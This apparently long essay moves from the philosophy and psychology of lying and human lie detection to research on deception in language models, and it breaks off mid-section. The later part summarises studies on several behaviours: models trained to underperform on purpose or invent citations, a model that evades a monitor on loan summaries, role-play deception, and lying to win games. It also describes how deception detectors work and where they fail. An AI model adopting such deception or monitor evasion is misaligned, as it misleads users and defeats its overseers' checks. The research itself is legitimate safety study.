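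Suppose an anthropologist writes down 1,000 of the villagers' statements. Of these, 950 are sincere statements about crops, relatives and the weather. The other 50 are about the villagers' gods, and the villagers made them up. Overall, the villagers are sincere 95 per cent of the time, which should be as much sincerity as a language could require. But if the anthropologist came to study their religion, all the statements she has collected about it are lies.

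She would be wrong to infer that each statement about the gods had a 95 per cent chance of being sincere. Lipton makes a related point about perception. A philosopher convinced that most of his perceptual beliefs must be true might still look for a justification for each, because any one of them could be false. The anthropologist's position is worse, because the lies aren't scattered at random. Like the rabbit trapper, the villagers are honest about things in plain view and lie about what she can't see for herself. Their honesty about the harvest may even make their stories about the gods more convincing.

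When the interpreter discovers the lies, she has to decide what to do with the rest of her notes. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues that lying damages a person's credibility more than misleading does. We can trust someone who misleads to assert only what he believes, but "We cannot trust the liar at all." This is too strong as advice to an interpreter. The villagers' lies about their gods are no reason to doubt what they told her about the crops, and if she threw out all 950 honest statements, she would lose most of her evidence for what their words mean. She needs to find out how far the lying extends, since people who are hiding a shrine on a hill may also lie about where they were last Tuesday.

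Lies of this kind can also help her, because a false story commits the teller to other claims. If the villagers say that nobody goes up the hill, they may have to explain the worn path, the smoke and the missing goats, and their explanations give her more claims to check.

Coady also argued that testimony gains support when it fits with other testimony and with what we perceive and remember, and Lipton finds this more persuasive than the argument from Davidson. If a villager's story fits the path and the smoke, the anthropologist has some reason to believe it, because the villagers would have had trouble arranging those things. She should give less weight to agreement among their stories, since they may have settled on them before she arrived. And if they lie only about the name of a god, there may be nothing on the hill that could expose the lie.

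## How people trust and how well they detect lies

If an anthropologist has no way to check what a villager says about a god's name, she has only the villager's words and manner to go on. Fricker thought that monitoring a speaker gives a hearer real protection, because most liars show some sign of lying. But hundreds of psychology experiments have shown that people are poor at spotting such signs. People still believe most of what they hear, and researchers disagree about why and how well this serves them.

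### Belief as the default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe each other passively. For example, a tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station follows his directions without considering whether he might have lied. She would consider it only if something triggered her suspicion, as a friend's warning that the locals enjoy misdirecting tourists might.

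Levine thinks this default suits people for two reasons. Communication couldn't function if hearers doubted everything, and most people are honest most of the time, so a hearer who believes what she hears is usually right. But believing by default also makes her easy to deceive when someone does lie to her.

Levine came to this view slowly. In his first experiment, as a graduate student, he and Steve McCornack made some participants suspicious. Even the most suspicious group showed truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence in them warrants. Levine at first attributed truth bias to lazy thinking and blamed it for people's failure to detect lies. He later decided that it mostly leads people to correct conclusions, and he chose "default" for his theory's name partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

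Levine's default closely resembles Reid's principle of credulity, but Levine is describing what hearers do, not what entitles them to do it. Hearers presume only that the speaker is sincere, and an honest stranger giving directions may still confuse two streets.

### How often people lie

The argument for the default depends on lies being rare. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. They counted any intentional attempt to mislead, including small lies and kind ones. The average was 1.65, which agrees with the common claim that people lie once or twice a day. But 59.9 per cent of respondents reported no lies at all, and about 5 per cent of respondents told half of all the lies, including one person who reported 53.

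Nearly everyone lies sometimes, but a few people lie much more than the rest. A single day is too short to show who never lies, but Serota and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which 77 students kept diaries for a week. Of these, 76 lied at least once, and the seven most frequent liars told about a quarter of the 1,058 lies recorded.

Serota and Levine (2014) found the same pattern in Britain, using a London Science Museum survey of nearly 3,000 people. According to The Psychologist, they classed 9.7 per cent of the sample as prolific liars, who averaged 6.32 white lies and 2.86 big lies a day. The others averaged 1.16 white lies a day and about one big lie a week. On these figures, the prolific liars told roughly two thirds of the big lies.

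In a later study, Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan had more than 630 people record their lies every day for three months. UAB News (2021) reports that about three quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, while the top 1 per cent told more than 15. Lies made up about 7 per cent of the participants' communication, and almost nine in ten were white lies.

All these figures come from people's own reports, and people may lie about how often they lie. Serota and colleagues point out that their survey found at least as many lies as most of the diary studies, although people usually admit to less in questionnaires than in diaries on sensitive subjects. Serota and Levine also cite research by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, in which people who reported more lies also lied more on other measures. This is good evidence that the surveys can distinguish frequent liars from infrequent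 ones. It is weaker evidence that the total number of lies reported is accurate, since someone hiding a fraud has a strong reason to leave it out.

### Telling lies from truths

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and a little under a minute long. Usually half the messages were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment, and couldn't check anything the speakers said.

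The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They accepted 61 per cent of the truths but caught only 48 per cent of the lies. Levine calls this gap the veracity effect, and it follows from truth bias. The judges called about 57 per cent of messages true. If they had done so at random, they would have been right about 57 per cent of the truths and 43 per cent of the lies. Their ability to tell the two apart added only four or five percentage points to each figure.

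Accuracy varied surprisingly little between studies. The best group averaged 73 per cent and the worst 31 per cent, but Bond and DePaulo attribute most of the unusually high scores to chance, because those scores came from small numbers of judgments. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than other people who judged the same messages. People who watched silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, so they learned almost nothing from a speaker's face and posture. They did a little better when they could hear what the speaker said.

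Levine suggests that people detect lies only slightly better than they would by guessing because a few people are very bad liars, while everyone else lies well enough to seem as honest as a truth-teller. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine adds that some people come across as more honest than others, and that for most people, how honest they seem is unrelated to whether they are telling the truth.

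Bond and DePaulo's figures fit this explanation if about one lie in seven is transparent. Suppose that judges catch all the transparent lies, and that they doubt the other lies exactly as often as they doubt truths, which is 38.7 per cent of the time. They will then catch

0.145 + (0.855 × 0.387) = 0.476,

or about 48 per cent of all lies, as they did in the experiments. This doesn't prove Levine right, since many slightly leaky liars would produce the same average as a few hopeless ones. But it shows how an average of 54 per cent could hide a large majority of liars whom nobody can detect by watching.

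People struggle to detect lies mainly because even the best cues are weak. Around the world, people say that liars avoid eye contact and fidget, which is mostly untrue. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether people fail because they use the wrong cues or because there are hardly any good ones. Street (2015) explains in *ALIED* that they found people's actual judgments follow the more useful cues, despite what people say about eye contact.

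Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which of 17 features of a statement, such as its coherence or amount of detail, differ between liars and truth-tellers. Each participant then judged four true and four invented accounts of a bad experience. Those who knew more about the cues found the true accounts slightly more credible, but they didn't find the invented ones any less credible. Whether participants watched the speaker, listened to a recording or read a transcript made no significant difference.

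### What the share of lies does to accuracy

The experiments show how people perform when half of what they hear is false. Hee Sun Park and Levine devised a formula for adjusting this to other settings. It multiplies accuracy for truths by the share of messages that are honest, multiplies accuracy for lies by the share that are lies, and adds the two. If *h* is the honest share, Bond and DePaulo's figures give an overall accuracy of

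0.6134*h* + 0.4755(1 − *h*).

This table compares a judge who performs at that level with someone who believes everything:

| Share of messages that are honest | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 60.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 48.9% | 10% |

When 90 per cent of messages are honest, the judge does much worse than the believer, because she rejects more than a third of the truths to catch about half of a small number of lies. The best argument for Levine's default is that people in a mostly honest setting usually do better to believe messages than to judge them.

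People's accusations of lying are even less accurate than their judgments overall. Suppose a hearer receives 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies, and judges them as well as the people in the experiments did. She correctly identifies about 24 of the lies, but she also calls about 367 of the 950 honest statements lies. Only about 6 per cent of her 391 accusations are correct, compared with 5 per cent if she had picked statements at random.

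A listener's judgment that a statement is a lie is weak evidence, because people label lies as lies only about 1.23 times as often as they label truths as lies. If one statement in twenty is a lie, a test would have to flag lies at more than 19 times the rate it flags truths before a positive result made lying more likely than not.

The experiments' use of equal numbers of truths and lies is therefore important. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of this even split.

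The formula assumes that people judge messages the same way whatever share of them is false. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of where they are likely to encounter lies. Bond and DePaulo also expect liars to choose the settings where people are most trusting.

Measures of accuracy also count all mistakes equally, but believing a lie can do far more harm than doubting a truth. If 5 per cent of statements are lies, believing is the better policy on average unless believing a lie does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. The difference is rarely that large for directions to the station, but it easily could be for a caller's request to move one's savings to a new account. Such a request would be worth checking even if nothing about the caller seemed wrong.

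### Vigilance in a crowded street

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, agree that people trust each other a great deal but deny that they do so blindly. They call the mental processes by which hearers assess whether to believe a speaker and a message "epistemic vigilance". They argue that a hearer wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to affect the hearer, which a false statement may do better than a true one. If hearers couldn't adjust their trust to this risk, they might lose more than they gained by listening. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues conclude that hearers must be able to adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides.

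The disagreement with Levine is partly about what happens when someone understands a sentence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose work influenced Levine, argued that people automatically accept what they are told and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. He showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert had predicted this error, reasoning that people would believe each statement at first and that the distraction would stop them from rejecting the false ones.

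Sperber and colleagues reply that these participants had no reason to care what "Monishna" means, and that learning it doesn't mean a star told them nothing interesting. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. A hearer can therefore understand a claim without believing it even for a moment. This is a serious problem for Gilbert's account but less of one for Levine's, because the tourist may be able to understand the stranger's directions without accepting them and still never think of doing so.

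Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. We trust other people not to bump into us, but we also keep track of where they are going without noticing it, and we pay closer attention when someone walks erratically. On this view, vigilance runs constantly in the background and makes trust possible.

They also ask how people who trust by default could recognise when to be suspicious, which is close to Fricker's objection to default trust. Levine could answer that a hearer can notice a trigger for suspicion without looking for lies. If a man says he came on the Sunday bus and the hearer knows there is no Sunday bus, she will notice the conflict just by understanding him. If so, the two views differ mainly over whether hearers also keep track of the speaker's honesty.

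### What keeps speakers honest

Drawing on research on lie detection, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) that speakers' honesty, not hearers' vigilance, accounts for most of the reliability of what people say. Hearers catch fewer than half of the lies they are asked to judge, so their vigilance doesn't seem to explain why speakers mostly tell the truth.

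Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies to Michaelian that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. Even if the two agreed about how often people lie, Sperber would expect more lying if hearers stopped being vigilant, while Michaelian would expect much less of a change.

The threat of punishment can deter lying even when people are poor at detecting lies. Suppose a villager would gain 10 from an undiscovered lie and lose 100 from a discovered one. Lying isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery is more than one in eleven. But the threat works only if honest people are reasonably safe from it. If hearers punished everyone who seemed dishonest, they would punish 48 per cent of liars and 39 per cent of truth-tellers, so a speaker would gain little protection by being honest.

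Discovering lies afterwards is much more useful, because it mostly affects people who really did lie. According to Levine, most lies that people discover in everyday life are discovered later, when the liar confesses or someone finds evidence. Bond and DePaulo add that people who discover a serious lie tend to avoid the liar and tell others about it. The 54 per cent figure is therefore good evidence against the idea that people keep each other honest by watching for signs of lying, but Sperber's reply still holds if vigilance includes remembering what people said and later comparing it with what happened. The economists' landlord deterred her roofer this way, by looking at each roof once the tiles were off.

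Sperber and colleagues mention that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an animal that has repeatedly given false ones. The monkeys may treat these calls as noise rather than understand and reject them. Karl's neighbours could protect their food with the same habit, but they would lose a few antelopes before they learned it.

### Leaning on the context

In his adaptive lie detector account, Street argues that people combine evidence about the particular statement with what they know about the situation, rather than relying on a fixed default. The evidence might be a confession or a telling detail, and the background knowledge might be that a friend rarely lies or that salespeople often do. People rely on the evidence about the statement when it is strong, but it is usually weak, and then they fall back on what they know about the situation.

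Truth bias is then an educated guess. Since most people are honest in most situations, a hearer with nothing else to go on will guess that the speaker is honest. A hearer who expects lies should guess that the speaker is lying, and Street reports that police officers, who expect suspects to lie, are biased towards disbelief.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this would be sensible. A verdict based on someone's manner barely changes the odds that he is lying, even where lies are common. If the chance of a lie was 60 per cent to begin with, judging from his manner that he is lying raises it only to about 65 per cent, so the situation matters much more than his manner. Street adds that a sensible guess may still be wrong, because people can misjudge how much lying goes on around them.

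He also complains that Levine's theory is hard to test, because Levine leaves his list of triggers for suspicion open and could count anything that makes people suspicious as another trigger.

Levine and Street compared their theories in a joint 2024 paper, which is listed in *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025). Both think that truth bias makes sense in a mostly honest world, so finding more of it won't show which theory is right. Finding disbelief among police officers won't either, because Levine could treat a police interview as a trigger, while Street would treat it as part of the context. Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data.

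Three kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- How quickly people disbelieve. If trust is the default, people should need extra time and effort to reach a judgment of "lie", even where they expect lies. Street cites experiments in which they reached it just as fast and as easily as a judgment of "true".
- What people think when nobody asks them about honesty. Levine would expect the possibility of a lie not to occur to them. If people adjusted their trust to the setting without any prompting or sign of effort, this would favour Street.
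- How the context and the evidence trade off. Street predicts that the same information about how often people lie will affect judgments less and less as the evidence about a particular statement gets stronger.

Levine's supporters can object that the experiments on speed bring lying to mind by asking people to judge whether a statement is a lie. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary based on truth-default theory, states that accuracy at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero" when nobody has raised the subject. If so, Street may be right about how people judge honesty when they think about it, and Levine may also be right that they seldom do.

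Making people suspicious doesn't seem to help them much in detecting lies. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe experiments from *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* in which participants who had been led to distrust the situation judged both lies and truths less accurately, partly because they relied on false cues. The commentary argues that trust helps where most people are honest and suspicion helps where deception is common, so it is important to know which situation one is in.

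### What helps a hearer catch a lie

People detect lies much better when they have something other than the speaker's manner to go on. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore how a speaker comes across and concentrate on what he says. Manner misleads because it varies so much from person to person. A confident, friendly person may be lying, and an autistic person may seem deceptive while telling the truth. An honest account may also lack detail. Levine, for example, has no visual memory, so he couldn't vividly describe something he had really seen.

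He recommends investigating before interviewing. An interviewer who already knows a lot can ask questions whose answers she can check, and can tell when an answer is implausible. In a study Street describes, people detected lies about a crime better after learning where it had happened and what the thief had taken. Levine finds that questioning a speaker makes observers more inclined to believe him, but doesn't make them more accurate unless the questions have a purpose.

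Brennen and Magnussen (2022) reviewed the main methods in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* and came to a similar conclusion. They think the best general advice is to let the speaker give a free account, then introduce independent evidence late and gradually. Suppose the anthropologist has a photograph of a villager on the hill path last Tuesday. If she shows it to him at once, he can say he was looking for a goat. If she first asks how he spent Tuesday, and then whether he went near the hill, an honest man will probably mention the path. A man with something to hide may deny being there, and the photograph will then contradict him.

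Even then he may not have lied, because people can believe their own false statements. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes this point about politicians. He might have forgotten a walk he took six months ago, but probably not one he took last Tuesday.

Knowing a speaker's motive can help even more. Street reports that in an experiment by Bond, Howard, Hutchison and Masip, people who knew the motive behind each statement judged almost all the statements correctly. But the motive in that experiment perfectly predicted who was lying, whereas an estate agent's commission, for example, doesn't perfectly predict whether the agent is lying.

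Methods based only on the wording of a statement are less promising. The most widely used is Criterion-Based Content Analysis, in which an assessor looks for features thought to be typical of real memories, such as unexpected complications or admissions of forgetting. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on an optimistic estimate, an assessor who wanted to catch 95 per cent of lies would also judge 75 per cent of true statements to be lies. If she kept false accusations down to 1 per cent of true statements, she would catch fewer than 9 per cent of lies. Even then, if only one statement in twenty were a lie, more than two thirds of her accusations would be wrong.

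Other researchers try to make lying harder, for instance by asking for the story in reverse order or asking questions that a liar won't have prepared for. In one study, a group of experienced American police officers improved from barely above chance to about 90 per cent accuracy after eight hours of training. Brennen and Magnussen still think this method is far from ready for use, because much of the evidence for it comes from a single laboratory and suspects could learn what the assessors are looking for. They also suspect that such experiments overstate how accurate assessors are. Someone who assesses a series of statements can learn what counts as short or vague in that series, whereas a detective usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with.

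Perhaps the most practical idea is to look for details that someone could check. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen gives the police less to check than one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Across 28 comparisons, truth-tellers offered more checkable details than liars. Brennen and Magnussen consider the evidence too weak for use in court, since most of the studies were small and the method's inventors worked on many of those with the strongest results. But an interviewer can always try to check the details, even if counting them doesn't help her detect lies.

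### Skilled deceivers with much at stake

Most of this research concerns people who lie because an experimenter asked them to. In more than half of Bond and DePaulo's samples, the speakers had no special reason to make themselves believed, and speakers and judges were often students at the same university. These conditions are very different from those of someone hiding a fraud or an affair.

The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make lies easier to detect. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that strong emotions show in a liar's movements despite his efforts to control them. When experimenters gave some speakers more reason to succeed than others, judges were slightly better at telling the more motivated speakers' lies from their truths. But this advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo compared results across all the studies. They also found that speakers who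 badly wanted to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. An innocent man on trial for his life may look guilty because he is afraid that nobody will believe him.

Bond and DePaulo also reject the complaint that researchers have studied only trivial lies. Studies have included lies told by murderers and lies told in criminal interrogations, and the detection rates stay within a few points of 50 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that high stakes alone don't make lies easy to detect.

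Lie-detection experiments are much weaker evidence about skilled liars than about ordinary people. Experimenters usually make all their participants lie, including those who hate lying or do it badly. A practised deceiver chooses when to lie and to whom. He can prepare his story, which experiments show makes lies harder to detect. He can also tell the truth about small things for years to build up trust, as Bond and DePaulo suggest the craftiest liars do. If Levine is right that judges' small success at detecting lies comes from a few transparent liars, then judges would doubt any other liar's lies just as often as they doubted the truth.

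But an experiment also prevents the judge from using her best ways of detecting a lie, which are making enquiries, learning what the speaker stands to gain and waiting to see what happens. When a fraud has gone on for years, an investigator with time to check bank records and question disappointed customers and former colleagues may do far better than 54 per cent.

Nobody knows how much better, because the evidence about how people discover lies in everyday life is also incomplete. Park, Levine and others asked people to describe lies they had discovered, and most of the answers involved physical evidence, other people's reports or a confession. These answers leave out the most successful deceptions, since nobody can describe discovering a lie they still believe.

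## Language models as agents that may deceive

An investigator who suspects a man of fraud can check his bank records. Because he is human, she can also assume that he needs money, fears prison and holds much the same beliefs from one hour to the next. None of this is safe to assume about a language model, a computer program that learns to predict how a text will continue by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers turn language models into chatbots like ChatGPT by training them further to give useful answers. In conversation, a chatbot only produces text, so someone who doubts what it says has little other behavior to check it against.

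*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, outlines how language models work. Given "The cat sat on the", a model turns each word into a long list of numbers. It then updates the lists through many layers, so that the list for "sat" can reflect that a cat did the sitting. From the last list it calculates a probability for every possible next word. It picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and starts again. Philosophers disagree about whether a process like this can involve beliefs. If it can't, a chatbot that gives a false answer isn't lying, because lying requires believing that what you say is false.

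### Whether there is anything to interpret

Interpretationists hold that a chatbot has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a good explanation makes predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. "The apple wanted to fall" fails because nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. "She wanted coffee" is a much better explanation because it predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want a fifth, and that she may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict a trip to a café.

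Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can make a similar case for language models, which solve mathematical word problems and reason about social situations with some success. A model does predict likely next words, but that description is hard to use for predicting what it will do. Beliefs don't explain well why models contradict themselves, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that beliefs don't explain shivering or slips of the tongue either, and nobody concludes from these that people have no beliefs.

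Their other argument concerns new names. Some writers compare a language model to a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people meant without meaning anything itself. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. A photocopied biography refers to its subject because its author did, but no author had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre.

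Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference comes from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its makers, the user or the reader, and they find difficulties with all four suggestions. If the model had its own beliefs and intentions, there would be no puzzle, because it could refer to Robespierre the way anyone does who makes up a nickname. They conclude only that interpretationists may hold that language models have beliefs and desires, and do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent.

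Goldstein and Levinstein require internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find good evidence of the first. In their main example, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small separate program used to read information from the numbers inside a model. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The evidence for stable dispositions is weaker. Models' play in games suggests that they form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein find this inconclusive because a model's outputs may not be stable enough for goals to explain them.

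In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the idea that a language model's outputs have any meaning to interpret. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, while everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although the other reading of "bat" would make her sentence true. Her intention therefore determines what she said. They extend this to all language, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and only the speaker's attitudes determine which one.

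They argue that language models have no such attitudes. "Bat" enters a model as the same numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant, and training only teaches the model which pieces of text tend to follow others. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writing also had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on it would presumably be identical to one trained on English.

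The point about "bat" is weak, because only the model's first list of numbers for the word has to be the same in every sentence. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, later layers adjust that list to the surrounding words, so "bat" can have one list in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. The point about the imaginary community is harder to answer, at least for a model that has only text to go on. It may be less of a problem for a system that also writes and runs programs, because its words then have results. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that those results also reach the system as text.

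They explain why chatbots' answers seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader would understand the trail by pretending that a competent speaker had written it. In their view, people likewise pretend that a chatbot is a rational and cooperative writer, and choose the reading that is likely to teach them most. Charity is then a useful pretence that reveals nobody's beliefs. On this view, a chatbot could still mislead people, and its developers would still want to know whether its answers conflict with information it uses elsewhere.

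### Four explanations for one false answer

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) credit a system with a belief to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough such examples.

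Suppose an estate agency's chatbot tells a buyer that a damp house is dry, although it told the agency's staff the day before that the house was damp. There are at least four explanations:

- It is lying to make a sale.
- Its training has left it with a habit of calling houses dry.
- It is treating the conversation as a scene in which it plays a salesman.
- Something in this conversation, such as a glowing brochure, has changed what it believes.

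Smith and colleagues compare the second explanation to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. One way to check is to see how it responds when its owner is obviously sceptical. A dog with only a habit would go on whining, whereas a poker player who thought his opponent had seen through a bluff would change tactics. Researchers can similarly vary what the buyer seems to know. If the chatbot stops calling the house dry when the buyer mentions owning a damp meter, simple habit is a less likely explanation.

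Even complicated behaviour can be a habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it if a monitor found that its summaries mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may only have learned to use harsher words for some applicants. Without further investigation, Smith and colleagues would guess the second.

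Researchers often obtain examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation, which makes it hard to tell lying from role-play. In one example from the MASK honesty test, the prompt tells the model it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, and also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. An author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader, and the same may be true of a model playing a role. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

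When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning and was very difficult to talk out of it. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, it would be wrong to mark its answer as a lie on the grounds that Gemini normally knows what it is.

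The usual way to find out what a suspected liar believes is to ask in a setting where there is no reason to lie. This works less well for language models because it assumes that the belief stays the same when the setting changes. An estate agent who tells his wife that a house is damp presumably still thinks so when he meets the buyer an hour later. But changing the setting may change a model's belief, so if a chatbot gives different answers in two settings, it may have lied in one or been sincere in both.

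Smith and colleagues point out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can reasonably assume that animals want food, safety and mates, but nobody is sure which desires a language model has, if it has any. An interpreter therefore often has to guess at its beliefs and desires together. Grandy's advice to imagine oneself in the agent's place is hardest to follow here, because no interpreter knows what it would be like to be a language model.

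Lewis's Method 2 is also hard to apply to a chatbot because it starts from conduct, and a chatbot's conduct consists of utterances. When a man calls a bridge safe but refuses to cross it, his refusal is better evidence of what he believes than his words are. When a chatbot gives two contradictory answers, neither is better evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act as agents, for example by writing software, because their actions can conflict with their statements.

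### Training models to hide a belief

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sometimes it contains an explicit plan to mislead, which makes the model easy to label as deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn against relying on the chain of thought alone, because it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If it were the only evidence, a deceptive model that wrote nothing incriminating would be labeled honest.

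In *Did you lie?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) nevertheless used written reasoning to build a better test. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the sentence, or have learned it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed their supposed lies were false.

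They then trained 13 models of their own by combining seven hidden behaviours with two versions of the Qwen model, leaving out one combination that didn't lie consistently enough. One model did badly on purpose at maths questions in English. Another invented academic citations about AI safety, and others assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. To make each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected answers from a model following them, had a second model tidy the answers, and trained the first model on the tidied answers without the instructions.

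Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which "I went" is "je suis allée" for a woman and "je suis allé" for a man. The models trained to assume a gender used that gender in 60 per cent of such cases with the older Qwen and 78 per cent with the newer one. On 94 per cent of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. The valley's travellers would have had this kind of evidence if the keeper had called the bridge safe but kept taking the long way round.

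The study also tested simpler lies across 31 models with publicly available weights, from small ones to some of the largest. The researchers chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then told it either to be honest or to lie. In half of the instructions to lie, they also told it to stick to its story if challenged.

Four detectors tried to tell the lies from the honest answers:

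- A judge, which was another language model, read the reasoning and the answer and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was that the model had lied.
- The Apollo probe looked for patterns of internal activity that had separated honest from deceptive statements in its training examples.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asked the model whether it had just lied and examined its internal activity as it answered yes or no.
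- The unrelated-questions detector asked 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looked for a pattern in how strongly the model leaned towards each answer.

Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On the trivia lies, all four did better on more capable models. The three that didn't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained models:

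| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues recognise that their method is circular. Researchers can include a lie in a test only if they already have some way to show that the model is lying. We can learn little from the score about a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

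Even if the 0.82 figure held everywhere, it wouldn't justify much confidence in a single accusation. Suppose the judge catches 82 per cent of lies, clears 82 per cent of honest answers, and reads 1,000 answers, of which 50 are lies. It will catch 41 lies and wrongly flag 171 honest answers, so only about 19 per cent of its accusations will be correct. That is better than the 6 per cent for people judging strangers, but much too low to establish what a particular model believes.

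The probes scored low partly because of the threshold the researchers chose. They set both probes and the unrelated-questions detector to flag only 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary responses, and that threshold didn't transfer well. Given a random lie and a random honest answer from the trained models, the Apollo probe would score the lie higher about 75 per cent of the time, so it had detected something relevant. But a user who meets an unfamiliar model has no labelled lies to help find a better threshold.

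Cooney and colleagues also ran the gender test on models that were instructed to lie rather than trained to. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these models, so training had probably made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors did badly even on the instructed models, which suggests they had never worked on this kind of lie. The researchers conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, but the detectors may still be useful alongside other checks. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and they note that models that learn to lie in some other way might differ internally.

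### Choosing one thing and announcing another

Researchers had to teach these models to lie, but Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, looked for deception that nobody had asked for. They had 18 models, most of them now several generations old, play simple games for points. In Matching Pennies, each player picks A or B, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the model needs a match and picks A. It then sends a message to the other player, who chooses next. If the message truthfully announces A, a trusting opponent will pick B and the model will lose, but if it falsely announces B, the opponent will pick A and the model will win.

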